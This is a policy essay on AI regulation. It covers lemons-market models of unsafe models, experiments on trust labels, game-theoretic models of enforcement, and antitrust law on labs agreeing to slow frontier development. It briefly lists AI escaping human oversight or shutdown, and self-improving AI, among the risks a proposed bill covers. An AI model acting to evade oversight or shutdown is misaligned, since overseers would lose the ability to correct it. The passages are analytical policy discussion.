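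One way to test the charge that a lab's proposals harm small rivals is to look at the revenue threshold it asks for. Lowering the threshold from $500 million to $50 million adds nothing to the costs of a lab with $50 billion in revenue, but a rival with $100 million in revenue would then have to comply, and a duty that costs $10 million would take 10% of its revenue. A lab that wants the lower threshold should be able to show that models from firms of that size are dangerous. A lab that asks for a higher threshold, or for duties that grow with its own size, is harder to accuse of harming small rivals.

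For open-weight models, the type of duty matters more than the threshold. A rule that requires developers to withdraw published models, or to monitor everyone who runs them, amounts to a ban on open weights. Requiring developers to test models before release, or to remove dangerous material from the training data as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, could reduce some of the same risks. A lab worried about safety might reasonably argue that these duties are not enough, but it should then say which tests a model would have to pass before its developer could publish the weights.

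A lab's response to amendments may be the best evidence of why it supported a safety bill. If legislators exempt small firms whose models pose little danger, or add a duty that open developers can meet, a lab that supported the bill for safety has no reason to turn against it, so one that withdraws its support was probably counting on the bill to burden its rivals.

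## Judging whether a rule raises trust and whether the trust is deserved

A safety rule can offset some of its cost if it lets people trust models they cannot check themselves. This happens only if the rule makes the models on sale safer and users notice. Trust is warranted only if it matches how safe and reliable a model is, so judging a rule requires measurements of safety as well as opinion polls.

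### How hidden faults drive out safe models

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain what happens when only the seller knows the quality. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse. In one of Akerlof's examples, buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does, yet no cars are sold at any price. If the price is $1,000, the cars on offer are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers refuse. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then stop offering them.

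Safe foundation models can disappear from the market when users cannot tell them from unsafe ones. Suppose users value a safe model at 100 and an unsafe one at 20, and know that half of all models are unsafe. They will pay 60, the average of the two values. A safe model costs its developer 70 per user, so safe developers leave the market, even though each of their models is worth 30 more to a user than it costs. Once users realise that only unsafe models remain, they will pay 20.

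If a rule removes a share *r* of the unsafe models, users will pay

20 + 80/(2 − r).

| Unsafe models removed | What users will pay | Can safe models sell at a cost of 70? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | No |
| 10% | 62 | No |
| 20% | 64 | No |
| 40% | 70 | Just |
| 60% | 77 | Yes |
| All | 100 | Yes |

A rule that removes 10% of the unsafe models therefore adds costs without bringing back any safe ones. The threshold depends on compliance costs and on the initial share of unsafe models. If complying with the rule costs safe developers another 5 per user, the rule has to remove about 55% of the unsafe models. If 80% of models were unsafe to begin with, it has to remove 85% even without that extra cost. If only 30% were unsafe, users would pay 76, and safe models would sell without any rule.

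A developer's reputation can solve part of the problem if users discover faults later. The argument also covers only harm to users themselves. If a model mainly endangers other people, its buyers may be right to trust it completely. More trust among buyers is therefore not evidence that the rule protects anyone else.

### Minimum standards and certificates

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, showed that quality falls in markets generally when buyers cannot see it, and that minimum quality standards make society better off in some markets but not in all. Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the problem is general and that a minimum standard may or may not help. Proof that buyers cannot see quality is therefore not enough to justify a minimum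 standard.

Even a minimum standard that works harms some buyers, because it takes away cheap products they were content with. Someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday verses may be happy to pay 20 for an unreliable model that costs 10 to supply. An accurate certificate would let that model stay on sale at 20 while safe ones sold for up to 100. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably do better than licensing. The case for a legal minimum is stronger when the unsafe model harms people other than its users, since a certificate leaves it on the market.

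Both remedies depend on what users believe. Suppose a rule removes 60% of unsafe models but users think it removes only 20%. They will pay 64, and safe developers will stay out of the market, even though they would sell if users knew the rule's real effect. If the rule removes only 10% but users think it removes 60%, they will pay 77 for models worth 62 on average. Safe developers will then return, but nearly all the unsafe models will still be on sale, and each user will overpay by 15 on average.

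### What people say and what they use

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

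The same survey found that 70% thought regulation was necessary, and Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 43% considered current rules adequate. These answers show political support for rules, but they are weak evidence that rules would increase use, because many people already use AI without trusting it. They are also weak evidence of whether people use it carefully, since 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% reported mistakes in their work because of AI.

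A newer survey of people in the United States and Britain, F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), found a similar gap. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 84% had two or more worries about them. More than a third of users rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. Among people who did not use chatbots, 51% would refuse to use them even with a strong security guarantee. F-Secure sells security products and so has an interest in such worries, but the 51% figure does little to help a company sell guarantees.

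Americans also tend to distrust the institutions that might vouch for AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked people whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14 (a negative score means more people distrust than trust them), and the federal government scored lower. The question was about using AI rather than supervising it, but the answers suggest that a government seal of approval might not reassure many Americans.

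### Experiments with labels and certificates

Few experiments test how regulation affects trust in foundation models. The closest evidence comes from studies of labels on chatbots, hypothetical hiring tools and automated financial advisers.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss people about an existing label for digital services. Each person rated their trust in AI in one high-stakes situation, such as a medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes situation, such as music recommendations, then rated it again after learning that the AI had earned the label. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 when the stakes were high and from 67 to 73 when they were low. These effects are small to medium. Everybody saw the label before the second rating, so some people may have raised their scores because the researchers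 seemed to expect it.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to groups. Their largest experiment had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the UK population. Each rated two fictional AI systems on seven-point scales. System A had a certificate for trustworthy AI for half the participants, while system B had none for any of them.

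| | Trust in A's competence | Intention to use A | Trust in B's competence | Intention to use B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on A only | 5.06 | 4.04 | 3.92 | 3.03 |
| No label on either | 4.27 | 3.40 | 4.21 | 3.32 |

The label raised people's intention to use system A by 0.64 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Two earlier experiments, with 128 and 232 people recruited through social media and direct messages, found increases of 1.1 and more than 2 points. The 0.64 figure is the better estimate because it comes from a larger and more representative sample. It may still be too high, because participants read that some systems had a certificate and that an unlabelled one did not, so part of the difference could be a penalty for lacking the label.

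The last two columns of the table show that people who had seen a label on A trusted B less and were less willing to use it, although nothing about B had changed. Small developers that cannot afford a certificate could therefore lose customers even if their models are just as safe as certified ones.

Other experiments found little or no effect on trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified it, and others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences. Neither assurance changed trust much. Learning that the investment had succeeded or failed changed people's ratings substantially, even though one result is weak evidence of whether an adviser is sound.

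The experiment closest to foundation models tested warnings instead of approval. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) randomly assigned 2,610 people to a flattering chatbot with no label or with one of three labels. Telling people they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would return. But the chatbot's advice swayed them almost as much as it swayed people who saw no label, so a survey of trust alone would have overstated how well the warnings protected users from bad advice.

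Who issues a label may explain some of the disagreement. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals had no general effect on trust in AI, but did increase it among people who trusted the issuing institution. People's existing trust in a system may also matter. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a theory that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little for those that people already strongly trust or distrust. Regulators should therefore test a proposed label under their own name and on the products they plan to cover.

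### Why regulators need discerning users

Labels and rules also depend on enforcement. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled this with evolutionary game theory, in which people gradually copy strategies that earn others more. In the model, users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI.

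In the paper's numerical example, a regulator receives 4 in funding when users adopt AI, and enforcement costs it 0.5. If users adopt AI regardless of what regulators do, a diligent regulator keeps 3.5 and a negligent one keeps 4, so negligence spreads however large the nominal fines for developers are. If users adopt AI only when its regulator has a good record, the negligent regulator gets nothing and the diligent one still keeps 3.5, so regulators do better by enforcing. But if enforcement costs 5, the diligent regulator loses 1 even when users adopt AI, and it stops enforcing.

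Developers in the example save 0.5 by ignoring safety and face a fine of 1.5 if a regulator is enforcing the rules and users have adopted the product. They comply only if

(share of users who adopt) × (share of regulators who enforce) > 0.5/1.5,

or one third. With 80% of users adopting and 30% of regulators enforcing, the product is 24%, so ignoring safety pays. If half the regulators enforce, it is 40% and safety pays.

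Governments could instead reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In the model, this can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers comply, regulators stop looking because they find nobody to catch, and unsafe developers return. Rewarding regulators for the faults they find in planted test cases might avoid this, because such cases don't run out.

The assumption about funding limits where the model applies. A private auditor funded by fees loses income if users stop trusting its approval, but a public agency may keep its budget however badly it performs. The result is more relevant to the auditors that American developers have begun to hire than to the European Commission. It also requires users to know who checked an AI model and how good that checker is. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) extends the theoretical model to include journalists and other commentators,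 who investigate developers or regulators and so give users one way to find out.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, treat trust as the behavior of checking less often. In their simulation, users and developers deal with each other repeatedly, and a user who finds a product unsafe stops using it. One type of user checks every time until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time.

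In this model, a few users who check whether a product is safe can protect everyone else. Suppose each of ten rounds of use is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 0.5 per round and the fine for an unsafe product is 0.1 per round. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, but averages 0.39 over the ten rounds from users who check and leave after the first. The developer therefore earns more by being safe if more than about 11% of users check.

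That protection can undermine itself, because users have no reason to keep checking when every developer is safe, and once they stop, unsafe products become profitable again. In the simulations with this weak fine, developers kept making safe products when checks were low-cost. When checks cost 0.5, the market swung repeatedly between safe and unsafe products, and when they cost 1, most users eventually stopped using the technology. If the fine is larger than the cost of safety, developers' behavior depends much less on whether users check.

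The assumption that these checks always reveal the truth is too generous for hidden faults. The F-Secure survey suggests that far more than 11% of users check at least some answers, but the errors they can catch are mostly visible ones. To check generated code for a security flaw, they would have to read a credible audit. Rules that make audit results public and easy to compare would reduce the effort this takes.

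### When a label promises more than it measures

Trust rose in the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues even though the AI systems were fictional, the researchers had designed the certificate, and participants could not know whether it meant anything. Wording alone can have a similar effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change people's judgements of specific situations, but it made them see the technology as more benevolent.

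Even an honest certificate may not cover what users care about. The Swiss label has 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and companies that earn it are audited twice more over three years. But it does not report how often an AI system is right. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed worried that a label without such figures would encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 thought that the "fair user interaction" category covered what they had expected.

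A misleading label does further damage if people stop checking because of it. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, developers can exploit users who trust them completely, so products could become less safe than before if a label replaces users' checks and the process behind it doesn't find faults.

Competition among certifiers can make their seals less reliable. In the earlier example, half of all models are unsafe. If every safe model passes any test and a strict certifier also passes 30% of unsafe models, a product with its seal is worth about 82 on average. If a lenient certifier passes 80% of unsafe models, a product with its seal is worth about 64. If users cannot tell the seals apart, unsafe developers all choose the lenient certifier, the price falls to 64 and safe developers leave. New York garages that test vehicle emissions and the big credit rating agencies also became more lenient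 when they faced more competition.

If users can tell the seals apart, safe developers choose the strict certifier, and users soon treat the lenient seal as a warning. Several certifiers are therefore less dangerous if an authority publishes how many faulty products each has approved. The Swiss interviewees doubted that users could tell the seals apart without help, and one compared competing seals to the roughly 20 organic food labels that shoppers already face. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, so the state has good reason to publish such records when audits begin in 2028.

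### When one firm's failure hurts its rivals

Users who cannot judge models individually may judge them as a group. Akerlof noted that the rewards of good quality then go mostly to the group rather than to the seller who provides it. Losses from a failure are spread in the same way. If a disaster involving one certified model makes users think that the rule removes only 20% of unsafe models instead of 60%, the price they will pay falls from 77 to 64. At that price, no safe developer can cover its costs, even if its own model worked perfectly.

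The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the best-measured example. According to INSEAD Knowledge, US university researchers found in May 2014 that Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted more on the road than official laboratory results showed. American regulators then ran their own tests, and the company admitted that it had used engine software to rig the laboratory results. The story reached the international media in September 2015, and until then buyers had no reason to doubt the official test results.

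*Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Bachmann and colleagues, estimates that the Volkswagen scandal lowered the value consumers placed on other German carmakers' vehicles by $2,057 on average and reduced those companies' annual sales by 34.6%. Internet searches and opinions on Twitter supported the explanation that the loss of reputation had spread from Volkswagen. The exact sizes of these effects depend on the assumptions of the paper's statistical model of demand.

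A company's failure can help or hurt its rivals. Customers who blame only that company can switch to another, while those who blame the whole group may stop buying from any of its members. German carmakers shared a national reputation for engineering, and AI companies could similarly share the reputation of a certificate, a voluntary accord or a foundation model that many deployers use. A regulator can limit the damage by quickly finding out which products have the fault and saying so publicly. If the test used to check the products was itself at fault, every product that passed it deserves renewed doubt, and reassuring users about the rest would create undeserved trust.

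### How to measure warranted trust

Asking people whether they trust AI before and after a rule takes effect cannot show whether any increase in trust is warranted. Researchers also have to measure how safe the models are and what users do with them. The following results would help distinguish warranted increases from unwarranted ones.

| Measurement | Warranted trust | Mere confidence |
|---|---|---|
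| How often users accept right and wrong answers | The gap between the two grows | Both rise together |
| Trust in models with different safety records | Rises most for the safest models | Rises equally for all |
| Known faults planted in models sent for certification | Certifiers find most of them | Most of the faulty models pass |
| Use of certified models after their certifier fails an inspection | Falls | Stays the same |
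| How often users check output | Falls only where faults have become rarer | Falls everywhere |

The first measurement needs tasks with known answers and a label that researchers assign at random. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. Without a label, users accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With a label, they accept 85% and 75%. The label raises trust, since users now accept 83 out of 100 answers instead of 66. But it also makes them less discerning, because the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers falls from 20 percentage points to 10.

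The label could still be worth having. Users accept 12 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones, so they gain overall unless a wrong answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. An overall gain may be true of recipe suggestions but is unlikely for drug doses, so the same label could help users of one product and harm users of another.

Submitting deliberately faulty models to a certifier comes closest to measuring what matters in the hidden-quality argument, the share of unsafe models that the certifier passes. In the example with safe models that cost 70, that share can be at most 60% before safe developers leave. An inspector who submits 50 faulty models and sees 40 of them (80%) pass would know that the certificate is too weak, regardless of survey results. The inspector would have to vary the faults and keep them secret, or certifiers would learn to find only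 those.

Researchers need to take these measurements both before and after a rule takes effect. For the Illinois audits, they have until the end of 2027 to record how safe the models are and how much people rely on them.

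## Letting rivals cooperate on safety without forming a cartel

Even if all labs prefer a slower, safer race, they may need an agreement to get one, because a lab that slows down alone falls behind and removes only part of the shared danger. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to supply less. If the leading labs agree to delay releasing better models, their customers get less for their money, whatever the labs' motive.

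The customers' loss can be large. If competition halves the price of AI of a given quality every year, and the labs agree to pause that progress for six months, customers end up paying 41% more than they otherwise would. The labs may gain even if the delay makes nobody safer. If two labs would each spend $500 million on new models that leave them level with each other, both save that money by agreeing not to build them. A lab's willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that a delay protects the public.

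### What American and European law forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. For these, the plaintiff need only prove that the agreement exists, and the court doesn't consider justifications. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then argue that it also has competitive benefits, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them.

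Safety is hard to use as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Labs would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint slowdown by arguing that rivalry makes AI dangerous. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert thinks this decision may prevent agencies from weighing lost competition against safety at all. Labs have a stronger defence if their cooperation improves competition, for example by creating a test that lets buyers compare models.

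Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. Companies can justify such an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Under European Commission guidelines from 2023, benefits to society count towards the consumers' share only if the affected customers are among the beneficiaries. An agreement that prevented a catastrophe could meet that condition, because customers would otherwise be among the victims. An agreement that mainly protected people who never use AI would be harder to justify.

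EU companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they are wrong. An exemption passed by the US Congress would not protect a lab from such a fine.

### Five kinds of cooperation

Antitrust risk rises with the number of decisions that rivals stop making independently. The table ranks five kinds of safety cooperation roughly from least to most risky.

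| Cooperation | What each lab still decides alone | Antitrust risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Everything | Low | Discussing prices or release plans |
| Common tests | What to do about the results | Low | Refusing some rivals access to the tests |
| Joint technical standards | Whether to adopt them, and its prices and dates | Low to moderate | Writing the standard to exclude a competing technology |
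| Agreed minimum safeguards | How far to exceed the minimum | Moderate | Treating the minimum as a maximum |
| Agreed delays | Its prices and current products | High | Having no independent check that the delay is necessary |

Labs can cooperate by sharing threat information, such as how a criminal group got around one lab's filters. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law lets companies share such information without antitrust liability, but in June 2026 political objections were still holding up its long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax. The law covers cyber threats, so it is less help to a lab that wants to warn others about attempts to build a biological weapon.

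Joint standards are common and usually lawful, but companies can manipulate them. In 1980 a US association voted on whether its electrical code should permit plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipe had recruited 230 people to join and vote against the plastic, which lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel company behind the recruiting could not claim immunity from antitrust law. Developers of closed models could similarly write a safety standard that no open-weight model can meet.

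Competitors have also won approval to set a minimum standard together. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers with more than 90% of European sales to agree to stop making and importing their least efficient machines. Buyers would pay more at first but save on electricity, and the Commission estimated the wider benefits to society at more than seven times the extra purchase cost. Its reasoning would be harder to apply to AI safeguards, because the risk of a catastrophe is harder to measure than a washing machine's electricity use.

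Agreements to delay releases carry the most antitrust risk because one of the main ways labs compete is by releasing better models sooner. A court could treat an agreed delay as a limit on output and declare it illegal per se. It might instead apply the rule of reason, since American judges are often reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement without examining its effects.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

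In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed three steps towards pacing AI progress. First, each lab would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

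Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, publicly agreed with the proposals that day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei had written that the US government should mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

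On 18 September four subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country and are seeking an injunction and triple damages. If 30 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for six months, the damages would be $180 million, or $540 million once tripled, and the court could make any one of the companies pay all of it.

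The plaintiffs do not claim that the labs' safety concerns are false, and they accept that each lab may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Their case rests almost entirely on the executives' public statements and on press reports. They present Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance.

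This evidence may not prove an agreement. Under US law, rivals can make the same decision for the same reasons without conspiring, and executives who praise an essay may be sharing an opinion about policy rather than making a commitment. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence that the labs acted together, but its importance depends on what they were working on. If they were exchanging information about attacks, that would be among the safest activities in the table. The plaintiffs must also show that a slowdown happened and that it harmed subscribers.

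The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remarks about a waiver as evidence that the labs knew of the legal risk. If courts accept that reasoning, a lab will be legally safer if it never asks publicly whether its plans are lawful, which would make cooperation harder for the authorities to supervise. When Stan described the complaint on 20 September, the court had not ruled on whether the case could proceed. That first ruling usually takes several months.

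### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Congress already had a proposal for an exemption before Amodei's essay. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered in June by Representative Bob Latta, would have protected exchanges of information about AI security risks, including exchanges meant to coordinate delays. On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which also protects agreements to delay.

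The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against foreign attacks. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) emphasises Chinese espionage. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) highlights distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training its own model on the original's answers. The permission to agree on delays could affect competition far more than either of these aims.

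The exemption covers a list of risks:

- theft or distillation by certain foreign countries, or other unauthorised access to a model;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of these harms.

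Ordinary reliability is not on the list, so the bill would not protect labs that agreed to hold back their models until the models gave better medical advice.

Suppose three labs agree not to train models above a certain size for six months because such models might help someone make a biological weapon. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, describing the risk and the restriction. They could then begin immediately, because the bill doesn't require approval or a waiting period. If customers sued, the labs would have to show that, more likely than not, they had acted in good faith and any purpose other than security was insubstantial. An email in which one lab's finance chief welcomed the savings could weaken that defence.

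Profit-seeking companies usually have several reasons for what they do, so this exemption would give a cautious lab less assurance than it first appears to. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase security risks overall, for example by letting a foreign developer overtake the American labs.

The protections for customers are weaker than those conditions suggest. The bill rules out price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information, but only under the exemption for sharing information. For agreed delays, customers would have to rely on the requirement that the purpose be security. They might never learn of an agreement, because the Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret. The exemption has no expiry date, and labs would not have to set one for their agreements.

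The bill had made little progress by the end of the summer. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* records its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk, another legislation tracker, listed no votes on it. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate attempt to pass an exemption as part of defence legislation.

### Whether the labs need an exemption

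Lawyers and critics disagree about whether existing law is enough. The table applies their positions to three agreements that labs might make.

| Approach | Sharing threat information | Agreed minimum safeguards | Agreed six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Usually lawful | Often lawful if labs may do more | Possibly illegal per se |
| Existing law with agency guidance | Clearer | Clearer, on stated conditions | An agency may promise not to sue, but customers still can |
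| Banks–Schiff bill | Exempt for listed risks | Exempt if they limit AI to reduce a listed risk, after notice | Exempt after notice, if labs can prove their purpose |
| No special treatment, with limits set by government | Usually lawful | Government sets the minimum | Government sets the delay |

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs can do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. This is convincing for sharing threat information and developing common tests, but less so for agreed delays, which existing law might treat as cartel behavior. Some opponents of an exemption accept that labs may be unable to agree on delays, because they think governments should set the pace. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to protect the public,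 so the best policy was to regulate them in advance.

The most common view among those experts was that the agencies should offer guidance but Congress should not create an exemption. Their comments, published in mid-November, suggest that the agencies had not yet given labs clear guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the company's plan. Officials can revise such advice more easily than Congress can amend a law. But a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* suit.

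An article in Just Security argues for a statutory exemption. It says fear of antitrust law is a central reason labs don't cooperate to reduce risks or give themselves enough time to check new models, though commercial pressure and personal rivalries also matter. OpenAI's weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind show that this fear did not prevent all cooperation, but the lawsuit that followed gives labs a better reason to be afraid. Of these approaches, only a statute could protect an agreement between private companies from a suit for triple damages.

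Others suspect that the labs want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", although it also suggests how labs could hold safety talks in the meantime. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout links the request to the industry's calls for its own regulator and for federal law to override state laws. In her view, all three would free AI companies from laws that apply to everyone else.

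Officials have been sceptical too. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. The Trump administration called the labs' approaches to Congress and regulators "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But the two requests can be consistent, because a lab that sincerely wants a slower race might ask for a law and, since a law could take years, for permission to cooperate until it passes.

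Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Amodei proposed the slowdown while Anthropic was in the lead. Amodei's essay gives critics some support, since he promises labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading lab's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival's scores 80. If neither may exceed 110, the rival can catch up. If each may improve by up to 10%, the leader can reach 110 and the rival 88, which widens the gap from 20 points to 22. Officials can therefore ask whether a lab would accept a limit that lets its rivals draw level, instead of guessing at Amodei's motives.

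### How European carmakers misused technical talks

A case from the car industry shows how cooperation on safety or pollution can go wrong. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a larger tank lets a car use more fluid and clean the exhaust more thoroughly. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about this equipment. Between 2009 and 2014 they also agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared sensitive information about their plans.

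In 2021 the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete by doing so. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The case was separate from Volkswagen's rigging of emissions tests. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or dividing up of customers.

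The Commission objected to only some of the carmakers' cooperation. It accepted their common design for the opening used to refill the AdBlue tank, their discussion of AdBlue quality standards and their joint work on software to control the dose. These helped every company build a working system without limiting how clean its cars could be.

Unlike the carmakers' agreement, the labs' proposals have the stated aim of doing more for safety than the law requires. But a joint safety minimum could easily become a maximum. A lab that would have spent 8% of its computing power on safety research to win over worried customers may settle for 5% if all the labs agree that 5% is enough. An agreement should therefore let any lab do more than the minimum and advertise that it does. The carmakers' case offers less guidance on agreed delays, because the Commission did not have to decide whether companies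 may restrict development when the restriction itself makes people safer.

### Conditions that separate safety from collusion

If the law sets a limit, labs can follow it without any agreement with each other, which removes most of the antitrust problem. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise proposes domestic regulation to control when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. Labs can lobby for such laws together because American antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government.

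If the labs draft a limit, a public body should at least have to approve it before it takes effect. The Banks–Schiff bill would require only notice. Approval is not a complete safeguard, though. Members of the New York Stock Exchange fixed their commissions until 1975, although the Securities and Exchange Commission had supervised the exchange since 1934. The Supreme Court held that this supervision protected the fixed rates from antitrust suits. The public body therefore needs enough staff and independence to reject a proposed slowdown. The same applies to the reported Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose approval would be little more than an agreement among competitors if labs wrote its rules without public review.

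Labs should not exchange prices, customer lists or product plans. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could confirm that a lab is keeping an agreement without revealing what it is training or when it hopes to finish. The evaluators would also need strict rules, because rivals can collude by passing information through a third party.

Any developer should be able to join a safety agreement on the same terms, including smaller labs and those that publish their weights. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines set similar conditions for joint environmental and social standards. Competitors must be free to join or stay out, participants must be free to do more than the standard requires, and they may exchange only the sensitive information necessary for the standard. A voluntary agreement to limit the pace of development would let labs stay out, but it might fail to contain the danger because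 those labs could keep racing. If members tried to stop them by denying them chips or cloud services, the members would risk an unlawful boycott, and only a government can properly compel a lab that refuses to join.

An agreement should also expire unless the public body finds that the danger remains. Release should usually depend on meeting a safety condition rather than on a fixed date. If one lab can make its model safe in two months and another needs six, making both wait six months gives the faster lab no benefit from its better safety work. If each can release once an independent test shows that its safeguards work, the faster lab gets a four-month lead, which gives labs a commercial reason to improve safety. That lead also gives them a reason to manipulate the test, so someone other than the labs has to run it.

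The public body should publish the danger it found, the limit it approved and its reasons for rejecting milder measures, but it could withhold technical details that would help an attacker. The secrecy in the Banks–Schiff bill goes much further. It would hide even the agreement's existence from the customers who bear its cost and excluded competitors, who would have the strongest reasons to challenge it.
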